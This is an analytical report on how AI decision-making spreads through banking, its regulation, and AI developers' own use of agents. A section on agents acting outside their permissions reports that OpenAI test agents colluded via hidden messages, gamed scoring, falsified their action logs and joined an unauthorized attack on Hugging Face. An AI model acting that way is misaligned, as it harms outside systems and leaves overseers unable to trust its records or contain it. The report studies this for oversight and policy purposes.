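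The US military's use of Maven, an AI-assisted targeting system from the software company Palantir, is a disputed example of humans approving decisions at speed. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, based on accounts from US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

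Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

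Amodei's reply addresses who had formal authority, but not how carefully anyone used it. The pace alone doesn't show how careful the review was either. If a single team had reviewed 1,000 targets in a day, it would have had 86 seconds for each, but 20 teams would have had almost half an hour, and planners could have reviewed some targets before the war. It is also uncertain whether haste makes people defer more. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites an experiment in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. A log of how long reviewers took and how often they rejected a target would be much better evidence.

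If outdated intelligence was the cause, even a careful reviewer could have approved the strike, because they would have checked the proposal against the same information. A loan officer who reads only the file that an agent prepared has a similar problem. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses economic theory to explain why a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. To retain some of that authority, the officer would at least need to see the original documents and be able to ask for more.

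### Whether people could take the decisions back

Even a conscientious officer might become worse at lending after years of reviewing an agent's work. The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies at four centers in Poland. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

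The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a different mix of patients or some other change could explain part of the decline. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes a specialist in clinical AI who also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

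| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors' results improved while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same as at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly gained any.

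The Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely for experienced doctors, at least for polyps of that size. But in an earlier randomized trial, much of the benefit of AI came from adenomas of 5 mm or less, and the Norwegian trial may not show whether doctors lose the habit of looking for the smallest growths. The doctors in the Norwegian trial also used AI for only 69 to 312 procedures each.

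Both studies covered much less AI use than a loan officer might have in a career. A bank that wants to be able to return to human lending could have its officers decide some files without AI. This would help preserve their skills and give the bank the unaided decisions it needs to judge its approval log.

### When AI checks the models

Banks could also use AI agents to validate models. This would hand AI part of "effective challenge", the critical review that is supposed to catch faults in other systems. As with other agents, US guidance leaves each bank to decide what controls to use.

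*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) warns that banks could easily overrate such agents. If a bank compares an agent with its old manual process, the agent gets credit for improvements that come from digital records and ordinary automated tests. The paper proposes running those tests without the agent first, and crediting the agent only with faults the tests missed.

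A demonstration used six versions of an invented credit model with five faults between them. Ordinary tests reported three of the faults. One of the other two was a developer's claim that the model predicted defaults acceptably, when 45 borrowers in one group had defaulted and the model had predicted 20. The demonstration compared five simple scripts that stood in for agents. Four of them found only the three faults that the tests had already reported. One of these four repeated the test results, and another accepted every false claim by the developers. Only the fifth script, which was written as the ideal answer, found the other two faults.

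This confirms that the scoring method can distinguish useful checks from useless ones, but no real agent has been tested. An agent that passed would also have to save enough work to be worth using. If setup cost $100,000, each validation cost $100, and staff time cost $150 an hour, the agent would have to save 34 hours per validation to break even over 20 validations.

AI checkers may also have their own form of automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave false findings to AI agents that had already read an image, and found that the effect depended on the supposed source of the findings. A validation agent that defers too much to a model's developers could make a similar mistake.

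Ahmadi Achachlouei would let agents propose findings but never waive a test or approve a model. That keeps formal authority with the human validator, who may still sign reports without checking them, like the loan officer. A bank could measure this by planting faults in a model and counting how many get past both the agent and the validator.

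## Whether risk moves to less regulated firms, suppliers and users

A bank can validate its models and test whether its loan officers are paying attention, but it can't stop applicants who get tired of waiting from using a lending app instead. If enough applicants leave, the bank's thresholds change which company hands the decision to AI but have little effect on how many decisions AI makes. Economists have measured this kind of movement in lending, and the two most useful cases are from the US before banks had AI agents.

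### Mortgages after the 2008 crisis

Shadow banks are lenders that take no deposits, so most bank regulation does not apply to them. Their share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, while regulators were making mortgage lending more burdensome for banks. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate how much of this growth was due to regulation.

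Buchak and colleagues used four increases in banks' regulatory burden: capital requirements rose, the treatment of mortgage servicing rights became stricter, lawsuits over mortgages multiplied, and the OCC took over supervising the banks of a regulator that had closed. Each change affected some places more than others because their banks were more exposed to it. The researchers compared how lending changed in the more and less affected places, a method called difference-in-differences. A national trend, such as the spread of smartphones, affects both groups and so largely cancels out. In all four comparisons, banks shrank where constraints were tighter, and shadow banks filled only part of the gap.

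The study's best-known figures come from a mathematical model of the mortgage market, in which regulation accounts for roughly 60% of the growth in shadow banks' market share and technology for roughly 30%. The split depends on the model's assumptions. An earlier draft, which Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* summarizes, put regulation at up to 55% and technology at 35%.

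In a later paper, first titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that shadow banks replace banks mainly in loans that are easy to sell. A lender without deposits can seldom afford to hold a 30-year loan, so it needs a buyer. The online lenders in the 2018 study relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support the market for ordinary US mortgages.

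Where buyers exist, the movement can be nearly complete. *The Secular Decline of Traditional Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2024) simulated higher capital requirements and found that banks lent less but total credit barely changed, because securities markets took over. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting reports that the same paper attributes only about a fifth of the decline in loans held by banks to capital requirements, and about half to falling deposits. This is consistent with the earlier 60% figure, which covers more kinds of regulation and concerns the growth of shadow banks in one market.

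Reliability thresholds may push away fewer borrowers than these rules did. A capital requirement makes a loan more expensive for as long as the bank holds it, while a bank can spread the cost of validation over many loans. If a bank spends $500,000 validating a credit model and uses it for 50,000 loans, validation costs $10 a loan. Delay could matter more than cost. Borrowers paid online lenders 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more in interest, about $450 a year on a $300,000 mortgage, apparently for better service. A bank that answers slowly because it is still testing its software could lose such customers even if its loans are cheaper.

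### The leveraged lending guidance

In March 2013 US regulators asked banks to be more careful with leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. Like the model risk guidance, this was officially only guidance. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that it had little effect at first. Large, closely supervised banks cut back only after regulators clarified their expectations in a list of answers to common questions in November 2014. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks.

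Kim and colleagues did not find that the nonbanks had laxer lending policies, but nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their new loans. If so, banks had stopped making some risky loans themselves but were lending to the companies that made them.

PYMNTS's *OCC Rule Shift Raises Leveraged Lending Risk for Banks and Nonbanks* describes research in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* which found that companies that borrowed from nonbanks spent more on acquisitions soon afterwards and became riskier. This can be true even if nonbanks are as strict as banks about loan terms, because their customers may still take more risks with the money.

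Banks' links to these lenders have kept growing. American Banker's *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* reports that banks' commitments to one type of nonbank lender, business development companies, rose from about $10 billion in 2013 to more than $50 billion by 2025. The guidance cannot explain all of this increase, since private credit (loans made by investment funds and similar lenders) has also grown for other reasons. Banks are repaid first, so they would generally be protected even in a severe downturn.

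It is also unclear how many of the loans banks would otherwise have made. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that private credit need not replace bank loans one for one, because its costs and terms differ. The Boston Fed's *Could the Growth of Private Credit Pose a Risk to Financial System* says that total risk may change little if nonbanks are taking business from banks, but grows if they are making riskier loans that banks would refuse.

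Two of the agencies, the OCC (2025) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew the guidance in December 2025, saying that it had pushed this lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter". They gave no figures and were defending a decision to loosen the rules, but Kim and colleagues' results support their claim about the direction in which the lending moved.

This history suggests that risk is more likely to move to less regulated firms when supervisors say clearly what they want. The OCC's November 2026 framework for AI uses words like "could" and "may", which makes it closer to the 2013 leveraged lending guidance than to the 2014 clarification. If banks largely ignore the framework, it will neither delay the handover of decisions to AI nor move risk elsewhere. Risk would be more likely to move if examiners told the largest banks exactly what they expected of an AI agent and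 nobody told their competitors the same.

### What would count as displacement of an AI decision

Loans can move to another lender without any decision moving to AI. A rule displaces an AI decision only if someone outside the rule lets AI make the same decision with more autonomy than the bank allows its own system, and does so because of the rule. This does not happen if a borrower leaves a bank for an app whose staff read every file, or for one that refuses applicants automatically but would have won the borrower anyway through better design.

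Partial displacement can make a rule look good on one measure and bad on another. Suppose a rule stops a bank from letting software decide 1,000 loan applications. A share *d* of the applicants go to an app that lets software decide, and the app's software makes errors *k* times as often as the bank's would have. The number of software errors, relative to what it would have been without the rule, is

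*d* × *k*.

If 30% of the applicants leave and the app errs twice as often, software makes 40% fewer errors than it would have without the rule. If 60% leave, software makes 20% more errors, though it decides 600 applications instead of 1,000. In that case the rule has slowed handover but increased the harm that software does, before counting any mistakes by the officers who decide the other 400. People who worry about errors and people who worry about loss of control could reasonably disagree about whether to keep the rule.

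### Lenders outside bank supervision

Lending apps are the obvious place to check whether risk moves out of banks, but the rules for banks and apps differ less for AI agents than for ordinary credit models. Under US guidance, a large bank is expected to validate its credit models and an app is not, but the guidance doesn't cover AI agents at either. Any remaining difference comes from examiners, who can question a bank about its loan agent but do not visit the app. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for credit scoring will cover apps as well as banks once they are in force.

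The Cambridge survey found that fintechs were well ahead of established institutions in using AI generally but barely ahead in using agents. It did not track whether customers moved from one to the other. Some firms outside bank supervision, such as the hedge funds mentioned earlier, are also cautious.

The mortgage study comes closer to individual decisions. Online lenders seemed to use different information from other lenders to set interest rates, so a borrower who switched may have faced a different automated judgment. Yet banks and nonbanks both run many applications through underwriting software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, because they want to sell the loans to those companies. For those mortgages, the same software already made much of the decision wherever the borrower applied.

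There is strong evidence that bank rules can move loans to less regulated lenders, but only indirect evidence that they have moved AI decisions there. Such a move is likely for personal loans, since applicants can compare offers on a phone and app-based lenders can sell the loans to investors. It is less likely for small local business loans because they are harder to sell.

### Suppliers, contracts and insurance

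A bank that buys an AI loan agent moves some of the work to a company its supervisor does not examine. More than half of British firms' highly material AI systems now come from suppliers. This usually doesn't meet the test for displacement, because the bank still makes the decision and remains responsible for it. But knowledge of how the system works moves to the supplier, along with choices about training and updates. AI developers also use agents inside their own companies, where bank rules don't apply.

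Responsibility moves to suppliers much less than knowledge does. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) says that suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If a bank pays $200,000 a year for an agent whose errors cause $5 million of damage, the supplier owes at most $200,000, or 4% of the damage. The bank therefore has a much stronger reason to test the agent than the supplier does, although the supplier could fix the fault most easily.

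Contracts can also spread bank standards to firms outside banking. A bank can refuse to buy an AI agent unless the supplier provides test results and gives notice of updates. It can impose similar conditions on a lending app whose loans it buys or finances. Some nonbanks have also adopted bank standards for models voluntarily, which makes commercial sense if they want banks as customers. But these commitments are unreliable if the bank can't check them, and its ability to do so is often poor.

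The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would test a supplier's AI once, and many banks could rely on the certificate. Each bank would remain responsible for how it used the system. The scheme would save a lot of duplicate work and give small banks access to tests they could not afford. But if the assessor missed a fault, every bank that relied on the certificate might miss it too.

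Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the company must then meet resilience standards. Under the government's plan, officials are to speed up the assessment of AI and cloud companies. Designation would help with outages and security breaches, but a bank could not use it to check whether an AI loan agent wrongly refuses applicants.

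Insurance could spread caution more widely, because banks, apps and suppliers all buy it. American Banker reports that standard policy wording has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover since January 1, 2026. Insurers have some reason to want this, since US lawsuits related to generative AI were almost 11 times as common in 2025 as in 2021. In the earlier model, handover came about 14 months later when a bank bore all the damage from errors instead of a fifth. Losing insurance that had paid the other four fifths would have the same effect.

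The actual effect on lending is probably much smaller. General liability policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, so few would have covered a wrongly refused loan. An exclusion also does little to deter a small company that would go bankrupt before paying a large claim. An insurer that covered only firms with well-tested agents would have more influence, because it would in effect set a reliability threshold for both banks and nonbanks.

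### Staff who use their own chatbots

A loan officer whose bank has not approved any AI tool can paste an applicant's file into a chatbot on a personal phone. If the officer follows the chatbot's recommendation, the bank records the decision as made entirely by a person, although the officer has handed most of it over to the chatbot. The officer is still bound by the bank's rules but is working outside its controls. No one has validated the chatbot for lending, and the bank has no log of what it recommended.

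The opinion article in American Banker says that most banks have a list of approved tools and ban others, but that a ban is not evidence that staff obey it. It also asks whether a bank's inventory includes browser extensions and personal accounts. That is a useful question, but the answer wouldn't show how often staff let unapproved tools influence a consequential decision, because drafting an email to a colleague with a chatbot breaks the same policy as asking it whether to refuse a loan.

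Restrictions on AI could plausibly lead staff to use unapproved tools, but surveys of firms are badly suited to measuring this because the managers who answer them may not know about it. A bank could learn more by surveying its staff anonymously before and after it introduces an approved tool. If unapproved use falls sharply, the earlier restriction was probably a cause. If it stays the same, staff may prefer their own tools. The result would affect how strict a threshold should be, since a bank may have more control over how staff use AI if it provides a mediocre assistant that logs every request than if it imposes a ban that staff ignore.

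### Customers' agents inside bank accounts

Customers can also hand decisions to AI without asking their bank. Madison Mills of Axios reported in *Scoop* (October 2026) that large US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. The agents generally had the customer's permission and password, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some had phoned the banks' call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

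The last claim is the most worrying and the least certain. It comes from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Banks also struggle to tell whether a customer directed an agent's action, so an agent that seems to act independently may be following instructions the bank never saw.

Morgan Stanley has blocked outside AI agents from customer accounts, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. Press reports in November also described restrictions on customers' agents at five large British lenders. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, calling it "just too risky" to let in any outside agent. Most US banks have authorized or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see balances but not move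 money. In the Agent Reliability Profile's terms, these banks are limiting the actions an agent may take, however reliable it is.

These restrictions slow one kind of handover, but regulators did not impose them, and where a firm blocks agents entirely, no agent can gain access by passing a test. Banks also have commercial reasons for the restrictions. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the brokerage blocks agents because it wants control over authentication and "the experience". An agent that can compare savings rates and move money overnight would be convenient for customers, but it would cost money for a bank that relies on customers not moving their savings.

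A block can also make the remaining use of agents harder to see. Customers who still want an agent may give it their password, which makes it look like a person to the bank. If the agent then sends money to the wrong place, the customer may struggle to get it back. A banking source quoted by Dunya News said that a transaction does not count as unauthorized if the customer shared the login details.

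There may not be much of this yet. Wurster, who gets a daily report of how often Schwab has blocked agents, said "not many", though the report can count only the agents that Schwab recognizes. Demand could grow. Family Wealth Report's *Compliance Corner* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey of more than 5,000 British bank customers, in which 20% said they would be likely to use AI that acts alone within preset goals. But people often don't use products they say they would, particularly when their savings are involved.

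If a rule kept a bank's own money-moving assistant at T1 and its customers turned to an outside agent at T4, the switch could meet every part of the test for displacement. The evidence does not yet show this, because customers may want an outside agent for other reasons, such as managing accounts at several banks. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes British banks racing to adopt agents that could move idle cash or adjust investments. If those agents are good, some customers may return to their bank's agent, which the rules would cover.

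### Chatbot advice and the regulatory perimeter

Financial advice is the most plausible case of a rule moving risk to less regulated firms. British firms need authorization from the FCA to give personal recommendations on matters such as investments, and the advice has to suit the customer. A general-purpose chatbot can produce something very similar without clearly falling under those rules. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then one of its executives, to examine this and other long-term effects of AI. In *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), regulated firms complain that they are restricted from giving the personalized help that unregulated AI companies offer. The UK government also says that people get money tips from chatbots but cannot get equivalent features from their banks.

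If the rules stop a bank's chatbot from telling a customer which pension to choose, a customer who wants an immediate answer can ask a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT instead. Regulated firms have an interest in making this argument, since they would like fewer restrictions on themselves or more on their competitors, but the mechanism is sound. About 26% of people in the Review's research trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, and few know that the formal routes to compensation will not apply.

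Most of this use is probably additional advice rather than advice that has moved from regulated advisers. Only about 9% of British adults get regulated financial advice. Even if all of them also trusted chatbots, they would make up about a third of the 26%. The others might otherwise have asked a relative, searched online or done nothing. Chatbots may help many of them, and the Review hopes AI will reach people who cannot afford an adviser. But the 26% is a poor measure of displacement because it probably includes many people who would not have seen an adviser anyway, much as growth in private credit is a poor measure of how many loans banks have lost.

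An AI that gives advice also has less autonomy than one that acts. A person who asks a chatbot about pensions and then fills in the form still formally makes the decision, although the experiments on human approval give reason to doubt how much they check the advice. The handover is much clearer when an agent also fills in the form. The Review describes a range of human roles, from operating an AI tool to observing an AI that acts continuously within agreed limits, and expects the rules to come under more strain as people move from operating to observing. It adds that money could in theory move between banks continuously if enough customers let agents look for the best savings rate. A mistake by an outside agent could then affect banks that never approved that agent.

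The Mills Review recommends that, within three to six months of the Review's publication in July 2026, the FCA study how people use general-purpose AI for their finances and whether this use lets companies avoid the rules. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to widen the regulatory perimeter (the range of activities that need authorization), or leave things as they are. The Review found no technology company trying to make financial services a core business, so the FCA still has time to decide. The Review also recommends a protocol for trusted agents, which would let a bank check whom an agent represents and what it may do. Customers would then have less reason to share passwords, and banks could replace blanket blocks with a threshold that a good agent could meet.

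### The data that would settle it

For each of these routes, researchers lack evidence about either how much autonomy the outside system has or whether a rule caused people to use it. Companies hold most of the missing data but have little reason to publish them.

| Route | What is known | Data that would test for displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lending apps | Past bank rules moved loans to nonbanks | The share of applications that each lender decides without a person, and where applicants go after a bank delays or refuses them |
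| Suppliers | Banks rely on systems they do not know well | Whether banks buy systems they would have had to test more strictly if they had built them |
| Staff | Banks ban unapproved tools but may not detect them | Anonymous reports of use in real decisions, before and after the bank approves a tool |
| Customers' agents | Agents are entering accounts, and banks block those they recognize | Counts of agent logins and payments, and whether customers use outside agents less when their own bank offers one |
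| Chatbot advice | Many people trust it, and firms report that rules restrict their own | What users would have done otherwise, and whether use falls when banks may offer similar advice |

The last row offers the best chance of a natural experiment soon. Britain has begun to let authorized firms make recommendations to groups of similar customers, which it calls targeted support. If some banks offer this through a chatbot before others do, researchers could compare how often customers of the early and later banks take the same questions to an unregulated chatbot. If that use fell clearly among customers of the early banks, it would be good evidence that people had been using unregulated chatbots because of the old restriction.

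## Whether sector rules reach the ways control over AI could be lost

Sector thresholds apply most directly to one way of losing control over AI, the gradual delegation of decisions by banks, hospitals and airlines. They barely constrain AI developers, which hand work to their own systems without asking any sector regulator. They only partly address agents that exceed their permissions or fail together.

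### Gradual delegation by institutions

A bank's validators can delay the handover of a decision to AI, and the British roundtables suggest that they sometimes do, but validators mostly judge one system at a time. If a bank makes 200 kinds of decision and hands 20 of them to AI each year, after each system passes its tests, people will make none of those decisions after ten years. Yet no validator will have approved anything unreasonable or had to ask whether the bank could still run without AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that sensible steps will accumulate in this way. A rule could address this by requiring a bank to run each important service without AI for, say, a week every year. The OCC's framework only suggests that a bank might rehearse for an agent's failure.

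Faults can also appear between systems that have each passed. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, list several ways this could happen. They work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, but they present their work as a research agenda, not an account of the bank's practices. One category is permissions that are valid separately but together allow something nobody authorized. For example, one agent may change a customer's address, another may send a replacement card to the address on file, and a third may activate a card on request. Together, these permissions could let a fraudster get a working card.

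Another category is an outcome that no person or system can answer for. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a mathematical result that checking a chain of group decisions for these gaps in accountability belongs to a class of problems for which nobody expects a fast general method. The result concerns the worst case, so a bank could still check a short chain, but it suggests that a bank with hundreds of connected agents can't expect to find every gap in advance.

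The larger weakness of sector thresholds is their limited coverage. Shops, employers, newspapers and most government offices have nothing like model validation, so even perfect thresholds in banking, medicine and aviation would not affect most delegation of decisions to AI.

### AI developers handing work to their own systems

A model that writes training code refuses nobody a loan, so bank guidance, medical device rules and aviation limits don't apply to it. Yet this work may matter more for control than lending does, because it shapes the models that banks, hospitals and everyone else will use next. Three developers published measures of it in 2026:

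| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and that agents finished unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led under human supervision | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% in October |

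The measures are too different to rank the companies. Anthropic's partly relies on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's estimate comes from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026). *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) points out that part of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate. Results also varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

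Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole and found that people remained involved where AI was automating parts of it. The 88% figure appears in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), which adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if AI sped up some steps while slower steps still limited overall progress, or if the newest models have changed the situation since the report. The formal assessment is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it is older.

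METR found a clearer effect at Anthropic. The company's scores on well-defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup, but it did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

By a bank's standards, these agents are very unreliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside the labs with a projection from benchmark scores. The projection gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. Developers delegate much longer tasks anyway, because a failed experiment usually wastes only some computing time and a researcher can discard the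 result. If the earlier bank model is applied to these developers, the damage per error, *L*, is small, so the developer's own bar, *f*, is low. Low reliability therefore holds back this kind of handover much less than it does in lending.

The same reasoning could fail if errors are hard to see. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who did nothing but review would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent activity. Runtime overstates the work to review, since an agent may spend hours waiting for an experiment. But people clearly can't check all of the agents' work closely.

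*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that, at least in the summer, people at OpenAI still made the main decisions, such as which research to prioritize and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But this was how OpenAI worked in 2026, and no outside threshold would prevent it from handing over the planning too.

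The controls on internal use come mainly from the companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* bases internal deployment on alignment tests and close monitoring. The monitoring covers all internal uses involving software tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Training takes place offline, and software halts it if a model reaches the internet anyway. OpenAI can also stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

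None of these is a reliability threshold, which is partly an advantage for control. A reliable agent can have bad aims, so a test of alignment is more relevant than a success rate. The weakness is that the company sets the standard and decides whether its own models have met it. Banks separate validators from developers to avoid this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case like Waymo's, though OpenAI concedes that it would be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

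Restrictions on one model can also move work to others inside the same company, much as bank rules can change which lender makes a loan. On August 7, OpenAI confined experiments with a forthcoming model, Astra, to more secure environments. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, computing power used for Astra fell by 59.2% in the following week, while use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total computing power for this work fell by only about 2%. The restriction mainly changed which models the researchers worked on, though it may still have reduced risk because it applied to the model that worried OpenAI most.

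### Agents acting outside their permissions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share AI models. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills internally, with reduced safeguards to reveal their full extent. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how it developed. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. Some found a way to exchange messages. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000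 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main goal seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway.

This happened outside every sector regime, because the agents were not making decisions about customers or patients, and a bank supervisor has no role in a developer's evaluation. Yet one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more than an internal prototype. A bank's tests on loan files would have missed this behavior, because they don't give a model hacking tools or a way to reach hundreds of other agents.

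An ordinary success rate might even have rewarded the cheating. The agents worked out how to produce correct answers without completing their tasks, and METR understands that the scoring software would have accepted those answers. The agents held back because they wrongly believed the software would also check their methods. A bank that counts how often an agent completes a file correctly could also reward cheating unless it checks how the agent did the work.

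The bank also cannot rely on the agent's own record. The OpenAI agents studied ways to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Many of the checks Hsu and colleagues propose depend on logs, so banks need separate software that logs an agent's actions and stores the logs where the agent cannot change them.

The incident doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use exceed their permissions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the message board were at most about 6% of the total. The hacking tasks and reduced safeguards were also unusual. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, and it did not examine a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI was allowed to remove confidential information from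 the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In aviation, an independent public body normally investigates a serious accident. Here, by contrast, METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. According to The Decoder, METR now wants such investigations to establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether training reinforced the behavior and whether the planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

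Sector rules can still limit what an agent does inside a bank. Singapore's model of checking each action before it happens would stop a loan agent from making an unauthorized payment. But technical limits can fail, as the isolation of OpenAI's agents did. A bank could also be attacked by agents it never approved, as Hugging Face was. Cybersecurity rules help against such attacks, but reliability thresholds for the bank's own agents don't.

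### Many agents failing together

The Bank of England has begun to treat loss of control over AI as a threat to the whole financial system. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, says recent incidents show how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. It adds that advances in AI are tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers. This is a judgment about risk, since no such crisis has yet happened.

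A small calculation shows why testing each bank's agent separately doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose 20 banks each use a payments agent that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of the agents fail on the same day is

*p*ⁿ = 0.001²⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰,

which means it will never happen. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a fault in a language model that all 20 agents share. All of them then fail together on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Each bank's own records look the same in both cases, with a failure on one day in 1,000. Adding more banks that use the model doesn't make the joint failure any rarer.

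Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this idea mathematically. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They also consider agents that react to one another. In a simple version of such a chain reaction, if each failure triggers *m* further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 / (1 − *m*)

failures, as long as *m* is below 1. With *m* = 0.5 the total is two, and with *m* = 0.9 it is ten. Once *m* reaches 1, the chain may spread until it runs out of agents. A validator can estimate how often one agent fails, but *m* depends on how all the agents are connected, which no single bank can see.

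In the July incident, many agents acted as they did because of what other agents had found. An agent tested alone would have had no message board to join. The 2010 flash crash shows a similar effect with much simpler programs. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, 2010) describes how a large investor used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Share indices dropped 5% to 6% within minutes and then mostly recovered.

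Each program did roughly what its designers intended, so all of them could have passed a test of whether they followed their instructions. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. US authorities later charged a London trader with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash, so it had several causes. Regulators responded with automatic pauses for single stocks. Sector rules can therefore address joint failure, but they do so through controls on the whole market, and a higher reliability threshold for each program would have done little.

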